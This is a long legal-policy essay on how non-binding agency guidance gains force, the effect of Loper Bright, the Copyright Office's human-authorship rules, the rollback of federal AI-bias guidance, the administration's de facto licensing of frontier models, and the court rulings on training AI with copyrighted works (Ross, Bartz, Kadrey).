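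Guidance has the most influence where an agency controls something people want, such as a registration or a permit, or can open an investigation they fear. It can have this influence even if the agency is wrong about the law, as long as following it is less burdensome than fighting it.

### Why companies follow documents that do not bind them

For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), Yale law professor Parrillo interviewed 135 people in eight regulatory fields between September 2016 and July 2017. Almost half worked in industry, a quarter were agency officials, and most of the others came from advocacy groups and unions. He began with a few well-connected people and asked each for more names. This is a good way to find people who know how an agency works in practice, but it cannot show what share of companies follow guidance. He did not study copyright or employment discrimination,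 so his findings apply to those fields only by analogy.

Parrillo found that companies often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance and that agencies sometimes refuse to consider exceptions. He thinks most of the pressure comes from the way Congress designed the regulatory scheme, and that companies would feel it even if the official who drafted the document wanted nobody to feel bound. In a much-cited 1992 article, the law professor Robert Anthony had instead blamed officials who set out to coerce companies while avoiding the procedure for issuing a regulation.

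He traces it to four features. A company may need the agency's approval before it can sell a drug or build a plant. It may face constant monitoring, in which case it will eventually break some minor rule and want the agency's goodwill. It may employ compliance officers, whose careers depend on good relations with the agency. And it may fear an enforcement case.

Parrillo breaks the fear of enforcement into four parts: the chance that the agency notices and opens a case (p), the cost of the case, whoever wins (C), the chance of losing (q) and the sanction for losing (S). A company that cares only about money will depart from guidance if doing so saves more than p × (C + q × S).

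Suppose ignoring a document would save a company $400,000 but carry a 30% chance of a case. Defending the case would cost $1 million, and the company would have a 70% chance of losing and paying a $2 million sanction. The expected cost is 0.3 × ($1 million + $1.4 million), or $720,000, which exceeds the saving, so the company complies. Even a company certain to win would expect to spend $300,000 on its defence, most of the saving.

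If the chance of a case falls to 1%, the expected cost is $24,000 and the company ignores the document. Many American employers are in roughly that position with workplace safety guidance. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has few inspectors, and people Parrillo interviewed put the average gap between inspections at 70 to 140 years. A former agency official told him that the average builder or manufacturer follows its guidance "not at all". Mine inspectors, by contrast, visit each mine four times a year and routinely give operators guidance.

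An agency can also have little influence through guidance even when it has the power to sue. In consumer protection, the Federal Trade Commission does not approve anything in advance and has no routine dealings with most companies. A former head of its consumer-protection bureau told Parrillo that its guidance generally cannot get reputable companies to go beyond norms they already accept. The commission's consent orders have more effect.

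An agency could relieve the pressure by granting exceptions. In his summary of the study, Parrillo writes that agencies often don't because competitors complain of favouritism and one exception invites requests for others. He recommends "principled flexibility", in which the agency explains each exception in writing and offers it to everyone in the same position. Few agencies have the staff to do this for every document.

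### What *Loper Bright* took away

Until 2024, agencies also had an advantage in court because *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), by six votes to two according to SCOTUSblog, and left judges to interpret statutes for themselves.

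In *Loper Bright* the justices kept *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), so courts may still consult an agency's reading of a statute as "a body of experience and informed judgment" (quoted in Cooley PubCo, 2024). The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours regulation, says the weight of such a reading depends partly on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is and whether it has been consistent. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025) reported that appeals courts were already diverging on how much respect *Skidmore* requires.

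The center found that agencies' success rate in court fell from roughly 70% under *Chevron* to 57% in the fourteen months after *Loper Bright*. In *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), the Americans for Prosperity Foundation welcomes the drop as a sign that the decision is working as intended. If the company in the example above has a 57% chance of losing instead of 70%, its expected cost falls from $720,000 to $642,000, and it still complies. Success rates across all kinds of cases are a crude guide to any one company's chances, but the example shows why a large change in court outcomes may have only a small effect on how companies behave.

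Guidance also stood to lose less from *Loper Bright* than regulations did. Parrillo cites research showing that more than half of appeals court opinions reviewing interpretations in guidance already used the weak *Skidmore* standard. Only four of the people he interviewed mentioned judges' deference as a reason to follow guidance, so the ruling matters most to someone who has already decided to sue.

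### The Copyright Office and human authorship

In March 2023 the Copyright Office published a policy statement on works that contain AI-generated material. It requires applicants to disclose such material, unless the amount is trivial, and to claim only what a person contributed. A few weeks earlier the office had applied the same approach to a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*. It registered the text and the arrangement of the pages but not the images, which the author had made with Midjourney, an image generator.

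The U.S. Copyright Office then asked for public comments and received more than 10,000, from 67 countries, according to its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025). The report concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors, at least with the technology then available. People can still own the copyright in their own text or drawings that remain visible in the output, in a creative arrangement of AI-made material, and in changes they make to it afterwards. Using AI as an aid does not remove protection from the rest of the work.

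Applicants have good reason to go along with this. The owner of an American work generally cannot sue for infringement until the office has registered the work or refused to. An owner who registers too late also cannot get statutory damages. A refused applicant may still sue but has to persuade a judge that the office was wrong. Applicants lose nothing by disclosing the AI-made parts, and hiding them puts the registration at risk. In Parrillo's terms, this is a mild form of pre-approval.

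The D.C. Circuit turned one part of the practice into precedent in March 2025, when it ruled against Stephen Thaler. The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the judges looked at what the statute assumes about authors. An author can own property, and the copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. The author's spouse and children can inherit certain rights, and transferring the copyright requires a signature. None of this makes sense for a machine, which the statute treats as a tool that authors use.

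Thaler also argued that the machine was in effect his employee, since the law treats an employer as the author of what staff create on the job. The court replied that this rule transfers the copyright in work a human has made. It declined to consider whether Thaler himself was the author, because he had given up that argument before the office. It held that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being", as quoted in the New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*.

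The judges based the rule on the statute, so it no longer depends on the Copyright Office's policy, and it remained in place when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Patent and Trademark Office's November 2025 guidance similarly excludes AI as an inventor but allows human inventors to use it. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that neither office, nor any court, has clearly defined how much a human must contribute.

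*Allen v. Perlmutter*, a suit in the federal trial court in Colorado, tests the office's view that prompts are not enough. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney, and the picture won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. According to The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*, Allen applied for registration without mentioning AI. The office knew about the prize, asked him to exclude the parts Midjourney had generated, and refused the application when he would not.

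Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* sets out the arguments. Allen says that the Copyright Office is holding AI users to a stricter standard than anyone else, because photographers get copyright even when chance plays a part in the picture. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in January, the government says that his prompts were ideas, which copyright does not protect, and that Midjourney turned them into a particular image.

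Allen is right that chance does not defeat a photographer's copyright. But a photographer surprised by a passing bird has still decided where to stand and what to frame, and Midjourney made most of the equivalent decisions in Allen's picture. His better point may be the number of prompts, because someone who rejects hundreds of versions and corrects each one exercises some control. The Copyright Office compared repeated prompting to rolling the dice again in its 2025 report, which is fair if each prompt starts afresh and less fair if each one changes a specific detail.

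The case was still pending on 28 May 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). A win for Allen would affect his own application and be persuasive authority elsewhere, but only an appeal to the Tenth Circuit could turn it into precedent. Even so, the Copyright Office would find it awkward to keep refusing similar applicants, since each could cite the same opinion.

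The office has no comparable leverage over AI developers, who don't need to register anything before they train a model. It released its report on training in pre-publication form on 9 May 2025. The report concludes, as quoted on Currier's blog, that many training uses are "likely to be transformative" but that whether they are fair depends on which works the developer used, where they came from, for what purpose, and what controls it placed on the output. Both sides can quote that conclusion in court, and it gives a developer's lawyers little practical guidance.

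### Who runs the Copyright Office

The Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, led the office when it issued all three documents. Trump fired her on 10 May 2025, the day after the training report appeared and two days after he dismissed her superior, the Librarian of Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fired Copyright Chief Temporarily Regains Job During Appeal*. He named Todd Blanche, a Justice Department official, acting Librarian. Perlmutter argued that only a Senate-confirmed Librarian can dismiss the Register. The administration relied on the Constitution and the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, which lets a president temporarily fill some vacant posts.

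A trial judge refused to reinstate her, but the D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling two to one, SCOTUSblog reports. According to Bloomberg Government's *Music Piracy, AI Lawsuits Top 2026 Copyright Litigation Calendar*, the majority was concerned that the timing suggested Trump had fired her for advice she gave to Congress. The dissenting judge thought she had not shown that losing the job in the meantime would cause her irreparable harm.

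The Supreme Court refused the administration's postponed request on 30 June 2026 in a two-sentence order (Roll Call, *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job*, 2026). IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026) reports that the justices called the denial "not a ruling on the merits". But they had already expanded the president's power to remove officials in *Trump v. Slaughter*, one of the two cases they had been waiting to decide, and IPWatchdog expects that to shape the outcome for Perlmutter.

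Perlmutter has kept her job so far, and the lawsuit continues. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perlmutter v. Blanche* lists new trial court briefs from 31 July and an appeal schedule running to 30 October 2026. Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* reports that the administration is still asking the D.C. Circuit to let it remove her. In June 2026 the House passed H.R. 6028, which would make the Register a presidential appointee subject to Senate confirmation, according to Techdirt, which opposes the bill.

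A new Register could withdraw the training report or relax the policy on prompts without asking for public comment, but could not drop the requirement of a human author, because the D.C. Circuit's ruling would prevent it. A sudden reversal would also weaken the office's position in court, since courts applying *Skidmore* give more weight to agency views that stay consistent.

### Hiring and credit

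The federal documents on biased algorithms did not last as long. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) published one in May 2022 on software that screens out disabled applicants, and another in May 2023 on unequal results under Title VII. The second used a 1978 rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. A program that forwards 60 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women has a ratio of one half, well below that threshold. The commission also told employers they could be liable for a tool an outside vendor had designed.

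In a May 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) wrote that a lender using a complex algorithm must still give a rejected applicant the specific reasons for the decision. In a September 2023 circular, it added that a lender may not tick the nearest box on the bureau's sample form if that box does not give the real reason. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, already required specific reasons, and neither contains an exception for models that are hard to explain.

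The Trump administration reversed the federal approach in steps. The EEOC removed its AI documents before the president issued his order on disparate impact, so the order did not cause the removal.

| Date | What the government did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | The EEOC took its AI documents off its website | Employers' duties under Title VII and disability law |
| 23 April 2025 | Trump signed Executive Order 14281 | The statutes, which an executive order cannot repeal |
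| 12 May 2025 | The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on many subjects | Lenders' duty to give specific reasons |
| 14 July 2025 | The regulator of national banks told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact | The ban on intentional discrimination in lending |
| September 2025 | The EEOC moved to close complaints that rested on disparate impact alone | Complainants' right to sue |
| December 2025 | The Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact part of its Title VI regulations | Title VI's ban on intentional discrimination |

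In Executive Order 14281, Trump told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to review their pending cases. The order governs federal officials but does not change employers' legal duties to applicants, because only Congress can remove disparate impact from Title VII.

The written rule for employers has not changed, but the EEOC has largely stopped enforcing it, which leaves most enforcement to rejected applicants. An employer who kept the agency's 2023 document can still use it as a sensible checklist, but a judge would probably give it little weight because the EEOC has abandoned it. The agency's new position would probably also get little weight, because it reverses the old one.

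Lenders must still explain a refusal, but federal examiners are less likely to raise unequal results with the lenders they supervise. Parrillo's study suggests this change matters more for banks than for other lenders. Banks deal with their examiners regularly and tend to follow what they say, whereas the CFPB had far less influence over the more than 15,000 other financial companies it covered.

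In November 2025 the CFPB also proposed changing Regulation B itself to say that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. Rulemaking is slower than issuing a circular, but a final regulation is harder to undo. Under *Loper Bright*, judges would still decide for themselves whether the bureau had read the Act correctly.

### "Voluntary" access to frontier models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order about the most capable AI models. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, it asks companies to give the government access to these models for up to thirty days before public release. The order also provides for a clearinghouse for companies and the government to share information on software vulnerabilities. It states that it creates no mandatory licensing or pre-clearance requirement. Just Security argues that the president could not have created such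 a requirement without authority from an existing or new statute.

Ten days later the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic using export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of the company's Mythos 5 model. Anthropic had to take its two most powerful models off the market altogether, according to *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026). The government let them return on 1 July.

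Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that the administration had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over limits on the military use of Claude, and suggests that the model itself was probably not the main worry. A grudge against Anthropic became a less convincing explanation on 26 June, when OpenAI confirmed that it would initially offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI agreed under pressure and said that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

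*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June. The government has shown that it can use existing export-control powers to force a company to withdraw a model after release. The argument is that a company that has spent heavily on a model will not want to risk losing it on launch day, so it will ask for permission and wait for an answer before releasing it, whatever the order calls this process.

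The administration answers this in the order itself, which disclaims any licensing, and in a narrow sense the denial is correct. A company that releases a model without offering early access does not violate the order, and no agency can fine it for that. Under a true licensing law, the release itself would be illegal. The evidence for the stronger claim is also thin, since it comes mainly from two companies in one month, and one of them had already fallen out with the government.

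Even so, the critics have the stronger argument about how companies will behave. This arrangement combines the two strongest pressures in Parrillo's account, the need for approval and the threat of a crippling sanction. Just Security expects courts to block any licensing scheme that lacks a statute behind it. But a court can act only if someone sues, and a company whose main product is offline has a strong reason to negotiate instead.

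The framework is also harder to follow than ordinary guidance because outsiders cannot read it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished it in early August and declined to publish it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) found that it was still unpublished in early November. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the wider pattern a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. This is close to the opposite of principled flexibility, because if the government relaxes its demands for one developer, the next has no written reason to cite.

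The latest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a public set of voluntary commitments that Trump and AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

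A company that misses those dates breaks a promise, but the accord does not make that illegal. The government could still make compliance a condition of federal contracts, or the Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken public promise as deception. The six companies also know what happened to Anthropic in June. An outside auditor costs far less than weeks without a flagship model, so they will probably hire one whether or not anybody could force them to.

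## Lower-court rulings on training AI with copyrighted works

Judge William Alsup, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* on 23 June 2025 that Anthropic could lawfully train its Claude models on books, but that fair use did not cover the library of pirated copies it had built. He ordered no payment, and his ruling did not bind other judges. Less than three months later, Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

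A trial opinion can move that much money because the judge who wrote it still controls the case. Alsup would have run the trial on damages, and Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Plaintiffs and companies outside the case treated the opinion as a forecast of what the next judge might do. Concord, Universal and other music publishers were already suing Anthropic over song lyrics. After *Bartz* made the downloading public, they asked to add a piracy claim. Their judge refused because they had waited too long, so in January 2026 they filed a second suit accusing Anthropic of pirating more than 20,000 songs.

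The first trial ruling against an AI developer's fair-use defence came in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, four months before *Bartz*. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) wrote that one district opinion that "barely engages with the relevant caselaw" would not change fair-use law overnight, but he expected it to please the plaintiffs in more than 30 other AI copyright suits. The Third Circuit affirmed the ruling nineteen months after it was issued.

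### The two rulings of Judge Bibas

Ross wanted a search engine that could answer a plain-language legal question with passages from court opinions. It asked to license Westlaw's content for training, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then bought about 25,000 training memos from a contractor, LegalEase. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages from court opinions, which the drafters labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions. The finished tool showed customers only text from the opinions, which are in the public domain, and never the headnotes.

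Stephanos Bibas, a Third Circuit judge temporarily sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, ruled twice in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. In 2023 he left most of the dispute to a jury. Shortly before the trial date in August 2024, he studied the material again, postponed the trial and asked for new briefs. In Bibas (2025), he replaced much of the earlier ruling and acknowledged that he had been wrong.

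Bibas first had to decide whether copyright protects headnotes, since they summarise public documents. In 2023 he had thought the answer depended on how much a headnote's wording overlapped with the opinion's. In 2025 he reasoned that a headnote can be original because its editor works like a sculptor, choosing what to cut from a block of marble that nobody owns. He then compared 2,830 headnotes, one by one, with the matching memo questions and court opinions. For 2,243 of them, he found the copying so obvious that no reasonable jury could disagree.

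Ross also invoked merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect a sentence when there is hardly any other way to express its idea. Bibas rejected the defence because there are many ways to state a point of law. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the appeals court also got merger wrong, and did fair use a disservice. The merger objection has some force for short, precise statements of law, where an editor who strays from the court's wording risks getting the law wrong.

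On fair use, Bibas went through the four factors and split them evenly.

Bibas found that the purpose of the use favored Thomson Reuters. Ross admitted that its use was commercial but argued that it had copied only at an intermediate step, turning headnotes into numerical data about how legal words relate. Courts had excused intermediate copying when software companies copied a rival's code to make compatible games or a substitute for a games console. Those cases persuaded Bibas in 2023 that a jury should decide, but in 2025 he distinguished them on two grounds. They concerned computer code, which is functional in a way that prose is not, and the copying was necessary to reach the ideas in the code, whereas Ross could have written its own questions. He then compared the parties' purposes under *Warhol* and found that Ross had used the headnotes to build a competing research tool.

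Bibas found that the nature of the work favored Ross, because writing headnotes takes less creativity than writing a novel. The amount used also favored Ross, because none of the copied text reached the public.

Bibas found that market harm, which he called the most important factor, favored Thomson Reuters. In 2023 he had thought that Ross might have created a new kind of platform that did not replace Westlaw, but by 2025 he saw no real dispute that Ross meant to replace it. He also counted harm to a potential second market, for data to train legal AI, whether or not Thomson Reuters had ever used its headnotes that way. Ross had the burden of proving that this market did not exist or would not be harmed, and it had not done so.

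The second market is the weaker half of his reasoning. The only sale the record shows Thomson Reuters losing there is one it had refused to make. An owner is entitled to refuse, but counting every unpaid training fee as harm comes close to assuming that the developer owed the fee, which is the question the court has to decide. The point made little difference in *Ross* because the direct competition with Westlaw was enough. *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025), filed by a group of Ross's peers, attacks the market-harm ruling on appeal.

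### What the Third Circuit decided

A trial judge can revise a ruling like this at any time before final judgment, as Bibas had just done. He also let the parties appeal before trial on whether the headnotes were original and whether Ross's use was fair. He considered both questions "hard under existing precedent", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026).

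While the appeal was pending, another Third Circuit ruling gave Ross some hope. UpCodes posts building codes online for free, including private technical standards that governments have adopted as law. The organisation that owns some of the standards asked for an injunction, and on 7 April 2026 the court sided with UpCodes on fair use (Reed Smith, *When standards become law, fair use kicks in*). Robertson (2026) warned in *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies* that AI developers might find the precedent harder to apply than they hoped.

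A Third Circuit (2026) order of 27 April gave each side seven pages to explain how the *UpCodes* decision affected Ross. According to a Third Circuit (2026) transcript, Ross's lawyer told the judges at the 11 June argument that *UpCodes* required them to reverse. Bibas had already drawn an obvious distinction between the two cases. People need to read a building code that binds them, whereas the court opinions behind Westlaw's headnotes are free for anyone to read.

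The panel could have avoided the AI question by holding that copyright does not protect headnotes. But the judges spent much of the argument on competition with Westlaw, and Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*, saw this as a sign that they might address the training question directly. On 29 September the panel did so, ruling against Ross on both copyrightability and fair use.

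Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote for a panel with Judges Restrepo and Bove. She called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes had a creative spark, and Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with their owner. The evidence of competition was strong. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, its executives hoped to replace Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Faisal reports that the panel considered the use only minimally transformative, which is slightly more favorable to Ross than Bibas's view.

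Bibas had noted in 2025 that only non-generative AI was before him, and Montgomery-Reeves repeated the caveat. Thomson Reuters had asked for a narrow ruling, writing in its brief that "This is not a generative AI case", according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. The company uses headnotes to train its own AI features, so it had little reason to want a broad rule about machine learning.

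Ross pointed the court to a Justice Department statement on AI, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support a fair-use defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

In December 2026 the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case, so its ruling still binds trial judges across the circuit, including those in the US Virgin Islands. Before the ruling in September, trial judges could disagree with Bibas's opinion. They must now accept that copying text to train an AI tool can infringe copyright even if the tool never shows anyone that text, but they can still decide that the ruling doesn't control a chatbot case because its facts differ.

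Some points that look settled remain open. Montgomery-Reeves did not decide whether Westlaw's Key Number System, its index of legal topics, is original, because Ross had not argued the point. Ross also did not contest on appeal that it was responsible for its contractor's copying, so a developer that buys training data from a supplier can still argue that the supplier alone is liable.

No court has set damages, and some of the copyrights may have expired. Statutory damages would depend heavily on how a court counts the works. If Thomson Reuters asked for them and each of the 2,243 headnotes counted as a separate work, the total would be between about $1.7 million and, for wilful infringement, $336 million. However, the Copyright Act treats the parts of a compilation as one work, so a court that applied that rule to the headnotes could award at most $150,000 for each registered compilation.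 Ross's lawyer, Yaira Dubin, said the ruling exposes AI developers to severe liability, according to Faisal.

### Where the two California judges part

Two days after Alsup ruled in *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025). Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Chhabria ruled for Meta. Both judges thought teaching a model to write was a highly transformative use, and neither saw evidence that the models gave users the plaintiffs' text. Meta's expert could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the authors' books.

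| Factor | *Ross* (Bibas, 2025) | *Bartz* (the training copies) | *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Against the developer: it built a rival tool | For the developer | For the developer |
| Nature of the work | For the developer: headnotes are not very creative | Against: the books are expressive | Against: the books are expressive |
| Amount used | For the developer: no headnote reached users | For: training needed whole books | For: training needed whole books |
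| Market harm | Against the developer | For the developer | For the developer, since the authors had no evidence |

In all three opinions, whoever won on purpose and market harm won the defence.

Alsup and Chhabria disagree about which kind of market harm counts. Suppose readers buy 100,000 romance novels a month across 1,000 titles by human authors, an average of 100 copies per title. People then use a chatbot to cheaply produce 1,000 more titles, which take a fifth of the sales. The average human-written title now sells 80 copies, although none of the new books copies a sentence from the old ones. Chhabria calls this harm market dilution.

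Alsup did not count market dilution as a harm. He compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing books, and he thought copyright law does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria rejected the comparison because schoolchildren cannot produce books by the thousand. He reasoned that the fourth fair-use factor concerns a use's effect on the market, and that no earlier use of books could flood a market this way. He thought authors who proved dilution would often win. The Copyright Office had endorsed the same theory in its May 2025 report on training.

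Chhabria has the better reading of "effect of the use", but his theory is hard to prove. Authors would have to show that AI-written books reduced their sales and that this would not have happened without training on copyrighted books. A model trained only on old novels and licensed text might also write passable romances. Authors can ease that problem by citing *Campbell*, under which judges consider the harm that would result if everyone did what the defendant did. Alsup's supporters can reply that copyright has never protected novelists from lawful books in the same genre, however quickly those books are written.

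The judges also disagree about pirated copies. Alsup treated building a permanent library and training a model as separate uses and judged each on its own. Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding not to train on them, so the value of training could not justify the library. He allowed a second library, which Anthropic made by buying printed books, scanning them and discarding the originals, because each scan replaced a paper copy. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as a step towards training and judged them by that purpose. He thought that using pirate libraries might count against a developer if doing so helped those libraries, but the authors suing Meta had not shown that it did. Their separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files while downloading them remained in the case.

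Both judges refused to count lost fees for training licences as harm, and Chhabria called the argument for doing so circular. In February, Bibas had counted harm to a potential market for training data, so the trial-court opinions conflict on this point.

Each California opinion contains remarks that were not necessary to the result. To rule for Anthropic on training, Alsup had to decide that competition from new books did not defeat fair use. He also had to separate the pirated library from the training. He did not need to add that pirating books that are for sale is "inherently, irredeemably infringing" even if a developer immediately trains on them and discards them. He said he was not resting the decision on that rule, because Anthropic had kept the books.

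Chhabria had to reject the licensing argument to rule for Meta. He did not have to approve the dilution theory, because the authors had offered no real evidence of dilution and would have lost either way. He also did not have to predict that training on copyrighted works without permission will be illegal in many circumstances. He wrote that the authors had "made the wrong arguments", and later plaintiffs could learn from his opinion which ones to make.

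Since no trial opinion is binding on other judges, a judge who agrees with the dilution theory can adopt it whether or not Chhabria needed it to decide his case. Whether he needed it does affect appellate review, because Meta won and so could not appeal remarks it disliked. The *Bartz* settlement ended that case before the Ninth Circuit could review any of Alsup's reasoning.

### One model, three sources of text

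Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on three batches of text: 1,000 novels it bought and scanned, 1,000 more it downloaded from a pirate site and kept, and 1,000 entries it copied from a rival's subscription database of medical summaries. It uses the database entries to offer doctors a competing reference service. The chatbot never repeats any of the text word for word.

| Source of the text | Following *Bartz* | Following *Kadrey* | Following *Ross* (Third Circuit) |
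|---|---|---|---|
| Bought novels | Lawful, both the scanning and the training | Lawful unless the authors prove market dilution | Open; the authors would have to show a highly similar purpose |
| Pirated novels | Training lawful; taking and keeping the files is not | Probably the same as for bought novels | Open; Ross did not use a pirate site |
| Rival's database | Open; the authors in *Bartz* were not competing with a product aimed at their own customers | Probably unlawful if doctors switch | Unlawful, on facts this close to Ross's |

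The damages for the pirated novels could depend on the judge. Under Alsup's approach, the developer would owe between $750,000 and $150 million in statutory damages if each book had its own timely registration, with the upper figure applying only if the infringement was wilful. Buying the novels afterwards would not undo the infringement, though Alsup thought it might reduce the damages. Under Chhabria's approach, the developer might owe nothing for the same downloads unless it also shared the files. Both judges worked in the same federal district, so which approach applied could depend on chance.

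The developer would most clearly lose over the database, because the Third Circuit's reasons apply to it almost unchanged. The developer is selling a substitute to the customers of the company whose work it copied. If the product were a chatbot, the developer would have the new argument that it writes its own answers, but the company would still lose the doctors who cancel their subscriptions.

A company's lawyers cannot choose the judge, so they have to plan for all three approaches. They will probably advise buying the books, deleting pirated files, and not using a competitor's material to build a replacement for the competitor's product. No court has ordered the industry to do these things, but for books, companies usually have to follow the advice in practice.

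### Whether *Ross* reaches chatbots

Chatbot developers can reasonably argue that *Ross* has little to do with them. Ross used a direct competitor's summaries to build a narrow tool for one profession. A general model is trained on billions of pages, most of them by people who do not compete with its developer, and writes new text for thousands of purposes. Bibas stressed that Ross did not need to copy, but a chatbot developer can argue that no model learns to write fluently without a great deal of human writing. If courts accept that argument, the software cases that failed to help Ross might help chatbot developers.

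The reply relies on the panel's reasoning. Montgomery-Reeves based the ruling on a similar purpose and direct competition, and a product that writes new text can have both. Ross lost even though its tool never showed users the copied material, which is usually the strongest fact in a chatbot developer's favor. Madigan (2026), who writes for the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents copyright owners, takes their side in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

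Bibas's reasoning about the second market, for licensing training data, would be the easiest to apply to other AI suits because it does not depend on what the product writes. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Federal Court Rejects an AI Company's Fair Use Defense* calls his recognition of that market very useful to plaintiffs in those suits. Publishers now sell such licences, so they can point to real prices, whereas Thomson Reuters had only a potential market. Chhabria's objection that this reasoning is circular is still a serious one, and a judge in California can adopt it.

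Writers' groups tried to introduce a more ambitious theory, market dilution, into the *Ross* appeal. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity told the Third Circuit that dilution is a recognised harm in AI-training cases. The theory fit the case poorly because Ross's tool generated no text, so it could not have flooded any market with new headnotes.

The reply succeeds for products that substitute for a particular source. A chatbot that answers questions about today's news from a newspaper's articles resembles Ross in the ways that mattered to the panel, and so does a music generator that supplies a café with background songs in place of licensed recordings. A coding assistant whose training data included some novels does not. Many chatbots are both kinds of product, and under *Warhol* a judge can find one of a company's uses fair and another unfair.

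### The pending suits

The largest test is in New York, where a judicial panel combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft in April 2025. Judge Sidney Stein oversees the pretrial proceedings, after which cases from other districts normally return there for trial. The suits were still pending in November 2026. An appeal from a fair-use ruling by Stein would go to the Second Circuit, whose decision could set precedent for federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

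The plaintiffs suing OpenAI are gathering the kind of evidence that the *Kadrey* plaintiffs lacked. In January 2026 Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. The conversations may show how often people use ChatGPT instead of paying for an article, or to get long passages from one. In October 2025 he let the authors among the plaintiffs pursue a claim that ChatGPT's summaries of novels such as *A Game of Thrones* are infringing copies. If they prove it, the case would cover ChatGPT's output as well as its training.

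The music publishers' original suit against Anthropic raises the question of output more directly, because it alleges that Claude reproduces song lyrics for users. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to order Anthropic to stop training on the lyrics while the case continued. She found that the publishers had not shown harm that money could not repair, and she declined to define a market for training licences while it was unsettled whether training needs a licence. Alsup and Chhabria both relied on the absence of copied text in the models' answers. A judge who found that Claude had supplied whole lyrics could therefore rule against Anthropic without disagreeing with either of them.

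## Lower-court rulings on Section 230 and AI products

Anthropic cannot use Section 230 against the music publishers, because the statute does not cover copyright claims. Companies rely on it in suits over defamation, fraud, addiction and violence, where it can end a case before the plaintiff sees any internal documents. Whether it applies depends largely on whether the company hosted something a user posted, recommended it by algorithm, or generated new text.

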